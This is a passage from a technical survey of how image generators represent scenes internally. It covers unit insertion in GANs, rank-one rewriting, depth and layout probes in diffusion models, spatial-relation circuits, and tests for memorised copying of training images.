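The insertions count against the simplest kind of copying. A generator that could only replay whole photographs could not add a door to one part of a building and leave the rest unchanged. On their project page, Bau and colleagues draw a similar contrast, between composing a scene from known objects and replaying a memorised image, and claim evidence for "some aspects of composition". The generator could still be copying parts of its training images.

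The follow-up also reports that switching off the 20 units that best match trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels, and that walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree then hid, and so had learned more than a summary of visible pixels. But the generator may not have computed the wall until the trees were removed. With the tree units off, the later layers receive a nearly empty area surrounded by wall, and they may fill it with more wall. One could distinguish these explanations by using the reading-out methods in the next section to look for the hidden window in the generator's activity while the tree is still in place.

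### States the generator never reaches by itself

All these experiments assume that a network behaves normally when researchers force part of it into a chosen state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and prove that replacing single coordinates will eventually produce states outside the natural range, for nearly any shape of that range.

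In the simplest case Grant and colleagues give, the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a state r√2 from the centre. That is about 41 per cent farther out than the circle's edge, although each coordinate occurs naturally. The researchers also found states outside the natural range in practice, with three common ways of intervening on language models.

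Such a departure can be harmless if it does not affect the later layers. It can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these might produce the answer the researcher expects. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this possibility by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways had no effect on ordinary test prompts, but interventions found by optimisation tended to use them. In one task, where the planted pathways showed up in the activity of individual units, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions worked mainly through those pathways.

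Given these results, the successful doors are better evidence of the generator's normal behaviour than the failures in the sky. Putting door values into a cell of brick wall probably gives a combination close to what the generator produces whenever it draws a door in a brick wall. Putting them into a cell of sky gives one that it may never have produced in training. A missing door in the sky could therefore mean that the generator applies something like a rule against doors there, or only that its later layers do not respond to a combination they never received in training.

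The method of choosing units also matters. In 2018 an optimiser picked the door units for their effect, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found hidden pathways taking over in that situation. The follow-up picked them by overlap in ordinary pictures and found the same pattern of placement. A hidden pathway is therefore a less likely explanation, although nobody has run the language-model test on an image generator's door units.

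### Changing a stored rule

Insertion changes one picture at a time. Bau, Liu and colleagues, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), changed the weights of the generator, so that a single edit affects every picture it makes afterwards. They treat a layer as an associative memory, a table that returns a stored value when it receives a key. The key k is the list of numbers that describes one position in the incoming feature map, for example 512 of them. The value v is the small pattern of features that the layer writes around that position. The layer's weights form a matrix W that turns one into the other:

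v = Wk

Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys. If all the keys were perpendicular to one another and had length 1, W could be the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ. Multiplying W by one key would then return exactly that key's value, because all the other terms would be zero. Real keys are not all perpendicular, so the researchers treat the trained matrix W₀ as the one with the smallest total squared error over all the key-value pairs.

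To change a rule, they require the layer to return a new value v* for a chosen key k*, while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C records how the keys vary together. In a purely linear layer, Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, v* − W₀k*, divided by the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. The output for any other key k changes by Λ times k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is close to zero if k has little in common with k* once the usual correlations are taken out. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers fix the direction C⁻¹k* and search for Λ numerically.

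A user can make such an edit by copying and pasting. To edit a horse generator, the user copies a helmet from a rider, pastes it on one horse's head, and points to a few other horses' heads to show where the rule should apply. After about eight seconds of computing, the generator draws hats on horses of many shapes and in many poses. According to Bau and colleagues, the training photographs contain no horses in hats, and the unedited generator never drew one.

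In 10,000 pictures of churches, the researchers tried to replace domes with other objects. With spires, 92 per cent of the dome pixels changed to the new object, compared with 49 per cent for trees, which are not normally found on towers. The parts of the pictures without domes hardly changed in either case.

They also removed watermarks, because the church generator sometimes drew text across its pictures like the marks picture agencies put on their photographs. In 1,000 unedited pictures they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely related to this text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed all 90 and changed little else. Individual units are evidently a poor guide to how this generator stores a watermark, which is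 a reason for caution about any count of units, including the count for windows in bedrooms.

The most interesting edit was meant to reverse the effect of windows on reflections in a kitchen generator. Normally, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops, and removing the window removes them. The researchers made 15 pairs of kitchens, with and without bright windows, marked the reflections and set the opposite brightness as the target. They tried the edit at each layer and kept layer 6, which worked best. In the pictures they show, adding windows to the edited generator's kitchens makes the tables darker.

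The same kind of small edit can reverse a physical relationship, put hats on horses or remove watermarks, so how easily a rule can be edited is no guide to whether it is true of the world. The generator also does not seem to store world structure in a special form that a researcher could recognise by looking at the weights.

The generator may have a real grasp of light even though a single direction in a single layer can reverse its rule for tabletops. A graphics program that calculated every ray of light correctly could also be made to darken its reflections by changing one sign. Still, light from a window also affects shadows, floors and the sides of cupboards, so one might expect the tabletop rule to be linked to these and harder to reverse. That one direction is enough looks more like a stored association between bright windows and bright tables. Testing what else the edit changes would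 help distinguish the two explanations. If reflections from lamps reversed too, even though the 15 examples contained only windows, the generator would seem to use one representation for several kinds of light, whereas a change limited to windows would make a narrower association more likely.

This work also bears on the door in the sky. Bau and colleagues drew small patches of the feature map with everything around them set to zero. From layer4 onwards in Progressive GAN, a patch usually shows the same object as it does in the full picture. This suggests that by layer4 a cell of sky already contains most of the information needed to draw sky. If so, the 492 units that the door experiment leaves unchanged could be enough to cancel the door without help from neighbouring cells. The 2018 sampling procedure hints at the opposite, so the direct test is still needed.

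### Insertion in newer generators

Researchers have since repeated this kind of intervention in diffusion models. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, including David Bau, worked mainly with SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express the activity at each position as a sum of a few features from a long list. A feature serves the same role as a unit in the GAN, but it can combine many neurons. The researchers can add a feature at chosen positions on a 16 × 16 grid while the model generates an image. Unlike the GAN method, this one finds its features without labelled objects.

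To measure the effects, they ran the model twice from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as an added object. They moved features from one run into the other, then scored how much closer the picture came to the new prompt and how much it changed overall. On most kinds of edit, up to 640 features did about as well as many thousands of neurons.

One of their observations resembles the fading door. A block of the network that mainly adds detail was good for local edits "as long as the context is relevant". They think its features often have no effect without suitable activity in other blocks. However, they based this on examples and did not vary the context systematically.

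Switching off one whole early block changed the sizes and orientations of objects and the framing of the picture, while most colours and textures seemed to come from a later block. In a model like this, a door could get its size from one stage and its material from another. A generator might then get the size right because it has learned about buildings, but the colour right because it blends neighbouring patches. A test that treats "matching the wall" as a single property could miss this difference.

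The closest successor to the five church doors is *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, which describes a tool for painting features into SDXL Turbo's pictures. One feature corresponds to hands held to the face in distress. Painting it onto a monkey makes the monkey raise its paws instead of adding human hands, and painting it onto a figure from the game Minecraft makes the figure raise its block-shaped arms. This looks like the door result in a much broader model, and it would be hard to explain by colour matching between neighbouring patches. Again, though, the evidence consists of examples.

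Goodfire also found features that are active only in the four corners of the picture or only along its top edge. These probably have a different origin from the letterbox unit, whose white bars were in the photographs, though they may look similar. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit information about where each position lies in the frame, and Goodfire takes these features as a sign that the model has learned its own grid. If so, they are part of how the network represents position.

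Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, reports larger numbers, again for SDXL Turbo. Baker looks for features that represent 20 kinds of object and tests both removing and inserting them, as the door experiment did when measuring causal effect. After a search to tune the removal strength, a classifier no longer found the object in 82.7 per cent of the pictures that should have contained it. To insert an object, Baker adds its features inside the outline of another object, such as sandwich features where the picture has bears.

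The insertion score compares the change in the classifier's output for the new object with the changes in its outputs for the other 19 objects. At its best, the method changed the intended output 2.6 times as much as the others. Because the score uses only these outputs, a sandwich that suits the forest floor and one that floats in front of a bear could score equally well. Baker inserts each object into pictures of 19 others, so the experiment could produce a chart similar to the original one of doors by background, but the published score is an average over all of them.

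## Reading depth and layout from a generator's internal states

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, such as depth or whether a tree hides a window. Probing doesn't change how the network runs, so it avoids the unnatural states that inserting door units can create.

### What a linear probe can find

The simplest probe is linear. At each position in the picture, a layer's activity is a list of numbers h, for example 1,280 of them. To predict the depth d at that position, the probe computes

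d = w · h + b

where w is a list of 1,280 weights and b is a constant, both the same at every position. Researchers fit w and b on pictures whose depth they know, then measure the error on other pictures. The probe can only weight the numbers and add them up, so a low error means that the layer already contains depth in a nearly finished form. A larger probe might work out the depth for itself from edges and textures. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025), a study of networks that reconstruct scenes from several photographs, limits the capacity of its probes for this reason.

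Even a linear probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one of the 1,280 numbers equals the depth exactly, but the next layer multiplies it by zero. The probe would read depth perfectly, but deleting that number wouldn't change any picture. A probe can also rely on something that is only correlated with depth. In photographs of rooms, whatever appears at the bottom of the frame is usually near the camera, so activity that marks vertical position would predict depth fairly well.

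One control is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture and input but random weights. If it does equally well there, training has added nothing the probe can detect. The other control is an intervention, in which researchers change the activity until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish, and check whether the picture changes to match. For a linear probe, the most direct way to raise the reading is to move h in the direction w. If the later layers don't use that direction, the picture stays the same.

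Language model researchers arrived at the same requirement. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that early work treated attention weights as a measure of causal importance, but later experiments showed that they were an unreliable one.

### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) applied both controls to Stable Diffusion v1, an early open text-to-image model. They generated 1,000 pictures from captions of web images, using 15 denoising steps for each. After discarding pictures that were offensive, distorted or without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), they had 617 left. They trained the probes on 246 and tested them on the other 371.

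The researchers looked for the relative distance of each pixel from the viewer and for the division of the picture into a salient object, meaning whatever stands out most to a person, and its background. A generated picture shows no real scene to measure, so they took labels from other networks, MiDaS for depth and TRACER for salient objects. The scores below therefore measure agreement with those networks.

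Chen and colleagues trained a probe for each of the model's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. They scored the probes' predictions of salient objects with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two regions divided by the sum of their areas. At the last step, probes on layers in the second half of the network averaged 0.85, while no probe on a randomised network scored above 0.30. The depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the randomised network.

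The randomised network is a fairly weak baseline for salient objects. When the researchers moved the objects' outlines by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, in pictures 512 pixels wide, the median Dice overlap with the original outlines was still 0.46. The objects must be large, so a fixed blob in the middle of every picture might score more than the randomised network's 0.30 without using any internal activity. The blob would be unlikely to reach the trained network's 0.85, because the pictures include people, vehicles, animals and furniture, and the probes picked up details as fine as chair legs.

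The probes could read the layout by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. They scored 0.84 for salient objects and 0.53 for depth, where lower is better. In one example, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. The researchers also probed the separate network that converts between pictures and the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion works. At step 5, the scores there were much worse, at 0.15 for salient objects and 0.96 for depth, so a linear probe could not have read the layout directly from the noisy input.

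This timing fits how diffusion models are trained, since even the first denoising step requires a guess about the finished picture. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies the process in more detail. It trains separate sparse autoencoders for different steps and uses the features they find to predict which kinds of things will appear where. If the shape of a building is largely settled by step 5, later steps can draw a door to fit it.

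Chen and colleagues also found that convolutional layers gave weaker readings than self-attention layers. The convolutional readings improved only on the coarsest grid, 8 × 8 cells, where a filter three cells wide covers much of the picture. Reading depth therefore seems to require information from distant parts of the picture, which blending neighbouring patches would not provide.

Depth is a property of the scene itself, but the division into a salient object and a background depends on how the scene is photographed. Chen and colleagues included this division partly because Stable Diffusion often draws a sharp object against a blurred background, as a camera with a shallow focus would. Like the letterbox unit in the living-room generator, this variable may represent a photographic habit.

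### Moving an object by changing the probe's reading

For the intervention, Chen and colleagues made five shifted outlines for each test picture, 1,855 in all. They restarted the generator with the same prompt and noise. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activity in the later self-attention layers until the probe read out the shifted outline, then let the network continue. TRACER found the salient object in each new picture. The median Dice overlap between that object and the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures.

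They did the same for depth by shifting the whole depth map and adjusting every self-attention layer in the first three steps. The median error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unaltered pictures. The later layers therefore respond to the directions the probes found. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion has variables for layout and uses them to make the picture. Late interventions could not effectively move the objects, which suggests that the network fixes their positions early.

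Some doubt remains because the researchers searched for activity that would make the probe give the desired output, and in language models that kind of search can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The baseline is also lenient because it involves no intervention. A stricter baseline would add a disturbance with the same shifted outline and equal strength, but in a random direction. This would test whether the probe's direction matters or whether any strong disturbance with the outline of a dog makes the network draw a dog there.

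In a smaller demonstration, the researchers copied an object's depth into another part of the depth map and then increased its distance. A second object appeared in the picture and receded, sometimes becoming blurred. The researchers had shrunk the copied outline by hand to keep the perspective correct, so the object's smaller size is not evidence that the generator follows a rule of perspective. Leaving the outline at full size would have tested this better, because a generator that relates distance to real size might then have replaced a distant car with something larger, such as a lorry.

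### Normals, albedo and shading

Depth is one of several scene properties that vision researchers call intrinsic images. Others are the surface normal, the direction a surface faces at each point; albedo, the surface's own colour; and shading, the effect of the light falling on it. Multiplying albedo by shading gives approximately the picture a camera would record.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, extracted all of these properties from a GAN that generates bedrooms. StyleGAN turns random numbers into a code w, which controls every layer of the image-making network G. The researchers searched for a fixed offset d such that, if G(w) is a picture of a bedroom, G(w + d) is the depth map of that bedroom. The same offset works for every bedroom, and the network's weights don't change. Each property has its own offset, and finding one typically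 took about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough.

Other networks again supplied the labels. On depth, StyleGAN had an error of 0.102 measured against ZoeDepth, the reference network, while four networks built to read scene geometry had errors between 0.124 and 0.139. This comparison is biased towards StyleGAN, because the search had fitted its offset to ZoeDepth's output. On surface normals, StyleGAN had the same advantage but did clearly worse than the specialised networks, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050.

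Two of the paper's other results are more convincing. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet the two maps, multiplied together, reproduced the original picture more closely than the reference method's maps did. They also searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture, but didn't find one. That failure makes it less likely that an offset can be found for whatever transformation a researcher chooses.

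They then changed the lighting in 214 scenes in 16 ways. Lighting should not affect which way a wall faces, but the normals from the specialised networks changed by an average of 8 degrees. StyleGAN's changed much less. The test may not separate a property of the scene from the look of the picture, because the new lighting was itself an offset to w, which the offset for normals may override. Relighting a real room would avoid that problem, but the researchers had no way to find a reliable code for a real photograph.

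Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What Do They Know?*, asked whether StyleGAN was a special case. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small change to a network's weight matrices. A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix has about 1.6 million numbers, but a change of rank 8, their default, needs only 20,480. These changes added 0.17 to 0.57 per cent to each model's size. The researchers recovered normals, depth, albedo and shading from GANs, an autoregressive model and Stable Diffusion, though depth was weaker in the face generators. The clear exception was a GAN trained on ImageNet, a very varied collection of photographs. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the pictures it generated.

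Unlike a probe, an adapter alters the network, so it may create some of the ability it is supposed to reveal. The researchers checked this by training the same adapter on an untrained copy of Stable Diffusion's network, where it failed to recover normals. They also compared the adapter with a linear probe. With 250 labelled pictures, the average error in the normals was 27.7 degrees for the adapter and 29.1 for the probe. With 4,000 pictures, the errors fell to 20.3 and 28.5 degrees.

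Du and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many layers, so a probe on a single layer would miss it. The adapter may instead have learned part of the task from the extra labels, using features that the generator's training had made useful but that did not yet represent surface normals. The failure on the untrained network does not rule this out, because an untrained network lacks those features. The objection is weaker for the result with 250 pictures, but the adapter had only a small advantage there.

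This study also tested Stable Diffusion on real photographs with measured geometry. Its median error was 12.5 degrees, slightly lower than the 13.4 degrees of the network that supplied the training labels, but its average error was higher, at 20.3 degrees compared with 18.9. DINOv2, a network that doesn't generate images, did about as well with a similar adapter, so a network can learn geometry from images without learning to generate them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that how generators use this information to make an image is still unclear.

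### Stronger models and measured geometry

Newer studies have extended these methods to larger models. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) cites two studies that found some 3D knowledge in both Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, though neither model was trained with 3D supervision. Video generators have more to learn from, because a moving camera shows the same room from several positions. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed several of them for depth, camera position and the 3D location of each visible point.

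On large, cluttered scenes, the best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, had a point error of 1.05, compared with 1.38 for Fast3R, a network trained directly to reconstruct 3D scenes, and 2.81 for DINOv2 applied to one frame at a time. Fast3R was slightly ahead on a collection of single objects that had been part of its training. The probes had four attention layers and could do some of the reconstruction themselves, but they had the same capacity when reading DINOv2, so this cannot explain WAN2.1-14B's advantage over DINOv2. The labels came from another network. In every video diffusion model tested, the middle layers gave the best readings at early steps, though not the first, much as in Stable Diffusion.

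Researchers can ask current image editors for a depth map. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, prompted three open models to repaint real photographs as maps of depth or surface normals, and compared the results with measured geometry. For normals in indoor scenes, FireRed-Image-Edit had an average error of 17.7 degrees, compared with 20.9 for Marigold, a diffusion model fine-tuned for such tasks. LongCat-Image-Edit averaged 67.9 degrees, mostly because it often produced a stylised picture instead of a normal map, but it was the best of the three at depth on the same photographs. A model's failure to draw the requested map is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information.

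It is hard to be sure that these abilities are untrained. Liu and colleagues describe them that way, and *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026), which found a similar error for Qwen-Image-Edit's normals, also says that the editors it tested had no training in depth estimation. But the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning the underlying model on depth, with another network as the teacher, though this may have been a separate experiment that did not affect the released editor. The editors may also have seen many depth and normal maps in training, since these are common on the web.

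In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Nano Banana Pro explicitly for vision tasks by mixing a small proportion of vision examples into its training. The examples for depth and surface normals were computer-rendered scenes, none of them from the test collections. Averaged over four collections, the resulting model placed 92.9 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true distance, compared with 91.8 per cent for the best specialised network. It still generated images about as well as before. Gabeur and colleagues infer that the generator already had the necessary representations and only needed to learn the output format. The small proportion of new data supports this, but it could still amount to a large number of examples.

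These tests on real photographs partly address the worry about labels. However, they measure how well a model estimates the geometry of an existing photograph, and a model could do that well and still generate images with inconsistent geometry. Bhattad points out in *What do Generative Image Models Know?* that generators which seem to represent scenes in 3D also make errors in shadows and perspective.

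Accuracy also varies with the type of scene. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best editor's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 86.8 per cent of pixels on one indoor collection, but for only 54.8 per cent on its outdoor counterpart, even after the researchers adjusted each map's scale and offset to fit. An internal variable for depth could be accurate enough to place a lamp on a bedside table but still give a poor estimate of how large a distant church door should be.

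### Two ways to get the same picture right

A probe can show where a model holds information, but not how the model turns it into a picture. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced those steps in models small enough to analyze in detail. They made 10,000 pictures of two shapes, one red and one blue, at random positions on a grey background, each with a caption such as "red square is above blue circle". They trained diffusion transformers on these from scratch, varying the text encoder. One version used T5, a pretrained language model whose vector for each word includes information from the whole sentence. Another gave every word a fixed random vector, with a code for its position in the sentence.

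Both versions learned the task with what Wang and colleagues call near-perfect accuracy. On a broader set of 264 prompts, the first version placed the shapes correctly in 81 per cent of pictures and the second in 84 per cent.

In the random-vector model, one attention head is mostly responsible for placing the first object. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own weights for selecting information. From the first denoising step, this head combines each image position with the word for the relation. "Above" produces a map across the canvas that is strongest at the top, and the map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head then tags the positions where the first object belongs. Between steps 4 and 8, a second head, two layers later, connects the tagged positions to the word for the shape, such as "square",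 and that shape appears there.

Removing the first head's contribution from the relation words cut the share of correct relations from 67 to 33 per cent, while removing other heads made almost no difference. Removing the second head's contribution from the shape words cut the share of correct shapes from 90 to 76 per cent. When the researchers gave the second head only position codes and the first head's tags, it still responded to "square" in the tagged places. These experiments give stronger evidence than a probe can, because they identify which head writes the variable and which head reads it.

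Blocking the T5 model's access to the relation word, by contrast, has little effect, because T5 has already mixed the relation into the numbers for the second shape. In "red square is above blue circle", the image model gets the square's position mainly from the word "circle". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the average contribution of "lower left" from the second shape's numbers and adding a scaled-up contribution of "lower right". The shapes moved accordingly and kept their colours.

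The difference hardly shows until the wording of the prompt changes. Adding "the" before the second shape leaves the meaning unchanged, but it reduced the T5 model's accuracy on relations from 81 to 50 per cent, while shapes and colours stayed correct. On average, the first object moved about 34 pixels to the left relative to the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide. The extra word had changed the numbers representing the second shape in a way that resembled a change of relation.

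| Text encoder | Main source of the relation | Correct relations, original wording | Correct relations with "the" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The relation word | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | The second shape word | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP (smaller model) | The second shape word | 81% | 82% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the T5 model's reliance on a single word for both the shape and the relation. But the CLIP model also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word and is unaffected, which complicates this explanation. How the encoder's representation of that word changes with the sentence seems to matter more than where the information is in the sentence.

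Large models may not share the weakness, since the three that Spingarn and colleagues tested worked almost as well without the encoder's sentence-specific information. Wang and colleagues also tried their method on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained text-to-image model. The model could vary the spatial relation to some extent for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, and some objects tended to appear on one side whatever the prompt said. For the prompt they studied most closely, a dog to the left of a human, the spatial information was mostly in the relation word but partly in the nouns.

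The comparison between the random-vector and T5 models is the most useful result for the question of doors and walls. Two generators can produce equally correct pictures by different internal rules, and only an unusual input reveals the difference. A set of well-matched doors, however large, is likewise compatible with several rules. The experiment differs from the door case in that the prompt stated the relation and the shapes were otherwise in random positions, so the models had no regularity to learn from the pictures themselves. A generator that fits a door to a wall without instructions has to get the relation from the rest of the picture. In a transformer of this type, that information would travel through attention between image positions, while the heads that Wang and colleagues traced connect image positions to words.

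### Looking for a variable that matches style

None of these experiments tested for a variable that makes a door suit its building. A probe could probably distinguish a Gothic church from a baroque one using the activity at a wall, but that would prove little, because the wall itself looks Gothic or baroque. A better test would probe the area where a door will appear, while it is still mostly noise. If the building's style could be decoded there, researchers could change the encoded style only around a tower far from the door and see whether the door's arch changed too. Even if it did, the result wouldn't show whether the pairing reflects how people build or what photographers choose to photograph.

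The closest existing work is *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026), which examines how diffusion transformers divide up the task of denoising. It separates two groups of weights. Query and key weights determine which other parts of the picture a patch takes information from. Value and output weights, together with the layers that follow attention, determine how the network uses that information.

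To test the first group, the researchers let a model denoise a patch while seeing only a limited number of other patches. When the picture had little noise left, choosing those patches by the attention weights for that picture worked better than any fixed rule, with a clear advantage at 32 patches. Under heavy noise, choosing the nearest patches worked about as well, and sometimes better. Selections from a model with 131 million parameters also helped one with 459 million. This suggests that the images, more than the network, determine which parts of a picture are relevant to each other.

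They then took models trained on one collection of faces, trained them further on a related collection, and copied only some of the changed weights back into the original models. Copying the query and key weights left the faces looking like the first collection, while copying the other group gave them much of the look of the second, including its facial shapes and degree of stylisation.

A church generator might work similarly, with one group of weights determining that the wall is relevant to the door and another determining what kind of door goes with it. But the face experiment changed the look of whole pictures and did not measure whether their parts suited each other. Repeating the experiment with two collections of churches in which the same walls go with different doors would test this matching, because the transplants could then show which group of weights determines which door goes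 with which wall.

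## Tests for copying and for bias in how images were collected

A researcher could know exactly which weights match a door to its wall and still not know where the match came from. The generator might have copied particular photographs, or it might have learned a pairing that is common in its training images but not elsewhere. These two problems need different tests, though people often confuse them because both come from the training images.

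### Searching for the original

The obvious test for copying is a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the training image most similar to each generated one. The result depends on how the search measures similarity. One simple measure is the root-mean-square difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a generator exactly copies a door that covers 3 per cent of the picture, and the rest differs from the original photograph by 0.3, the distance for the whole image is 0.3 × √0.97, or about 0.295. The copied door lowers the distance by only 0.005. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted a picture from a large model as a copy if this distance was at most 0.15, so their measure would miss the door.

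Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, also looked for copied regions. They say a picture replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as a flip. They explain that a single overall distance between images cannot detect this. A generated picture that takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another should count as close to both. But two things that are close to a third must also be fairly close to each other, so the two photographs would have to count as similar even if they were unrelated. They instead split the numbers that describe each image into chunks and use only the best-matching chunk.

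Whether a search finds copied images depends heavily on the search method. In one test, a diffusion model painted a new scene around a patch that covered a fifth of a photograph. A network built for copy detection scored 96 out of 100 at finding the source photograph, while CLIP scored 9. A search that finds no copied doors is therefore weak evidence against copying unless the same method can find doors that researchers have planted.

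A search for copies can also produce false matches. In CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches that Nasr and colleagues found within a distance of 0.05 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore switched to measuring whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the 50 nearest. Church pictures with a lot of sky would need the same precaution.

### How much the early diffusion models copied

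Both teams tested Stable Diffusion v1.4. Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 randomly chosen training captions and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 per cent, had a similarity score above 0.5, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among them. This figure is only a rough guide to the rate of copying, because some of the 170 may not be copies and the search, which covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, must have missed other copies.

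In one example, the copied object suits its surroundings. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20 per cent of the pictures included one particular sofa from the training images. Sellers had probably advertised many different prints above the same sofa in a stock photograph, and that repetition would have made the generator likely to copy it. Someone who saw only one of the pictures might conclude instead that the generator knows how people furnish a living room.

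Nasr and colleagues generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared it with the training images. They confirmed 94 copies by measuring the distance between images, and 109 when they also judged by eye. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. These figures do not give the chance that an ordinary generated picture is a copy, because the researchers chose captions that were likely to produce one. They also exclude copies of only part of an image, such as the sofa.

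Midjourney v6, a later commercial generator, also appears to have memorised some of its training images. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses a set of 10 such images.

### When copying sets in

Somepalli and colleagues trained smaller diffusion models on celebrity faces and found that copying fell as the number of training images grew. The model trained on 300 faces mostly produced copies. The one trained on 3,000 copied only occasionally. With the full collection of 30,000, the training faces closest to the model's outputs were similar but not the same.

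Dodson, Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026). When they trained a model on 1,000 images, 92.2 per cent of its samples were copies, and when they trained one on 50,000, none were. They counted a sample as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule would miss copies of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest images would be equally close.

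The test also used only 256 samples. Nasr and colleagues had found 1,280 different copied images among about a million pictures from models trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images each. That is about one for every 800 pictures, so a set of 256 could easily contain none. Copying in models with plenty of training data is better described as rare than absent.

Dodson and colleagues also found the stage of denoising at which copying arises by swapping one model for the other at certain noise levels. When the 50,000-image model handled the middle levels, the other model's rate of copying fell from 92.2 per cent to zero. The reverse swap raised the 50,000-image model's rate from zero to 92.2 per cent. Swapping the models at the heaviest or lightest noise levels made almost no difference. Their explanation is that under heavy noise many training images are still plausible originals, so the best guess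 is a blend of them. At middle levels, one training image is often much more plausible than the rest. Under light noise, the training examples cover too little of the space of possible pictures to teach the network to copy when it receives a new one.

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training error would only copy its training images, as the next section explains, so something must keep real models from reaching it. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) derive a condition for copying in simplified models where each pixel depends on only part of the noisy picture. Such a model copies if that part carries more information about the original image than the logarithm of the number of training images. The limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 images and 17 bits for 100,000. Copying in these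 models therefore depends on both the number of training images and how much of the picture each pixel can use.

### Two generators with no photographs in common

The split-data test checks for copying without searching the training photographs for matches. Researchers train two generators on separate sets of photographs from the same collection, start both from the same noise, and compare the pictures. If each generator copies, the two pictures will differ, because the generators share no training photographs.

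Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ran this test on faces of 80 × 80 pixels. With up to 100 training faces each, the two models reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, each produced a face resembling one of its training faces, but with distorted areas. With 100,000, both produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble any in either training set.

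Bedroom images showed a similar change. A model trained on 100 bedrooms combined patches from different training images into mosaics, while two models, each trained on 20,000 smaller pictures, produced new bedrooms nearly identical to each other's. The number of photographs needed for this change varies with the network, the image size and the subject.

This test is better than a nearest-neighbour search at checking for copied regions. If both generators draw the same door in the same place, neither can have copied it from a photograph that only it had seen, though both could have copied a door that appears in both training sets. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates before training, but they compared whole images, which would not catch the same sofa with different prints hanging above it.

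The agreement between the models weakens when the noise is very faint. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) repeated the experiment with 100,000 faces per model, then added noise to clean photographs and compared the directions in which the two models changed them. Under heavy noise the directions were very similar. At the lowest noise level, 0.001, their similarity was 0.55, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would score close to 0. Noise at this level is too faint to see, and the finished pictures still looked alike. The two models may therefore agree on an object's shape but differ in its finest texture.

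### Why the two generators agree

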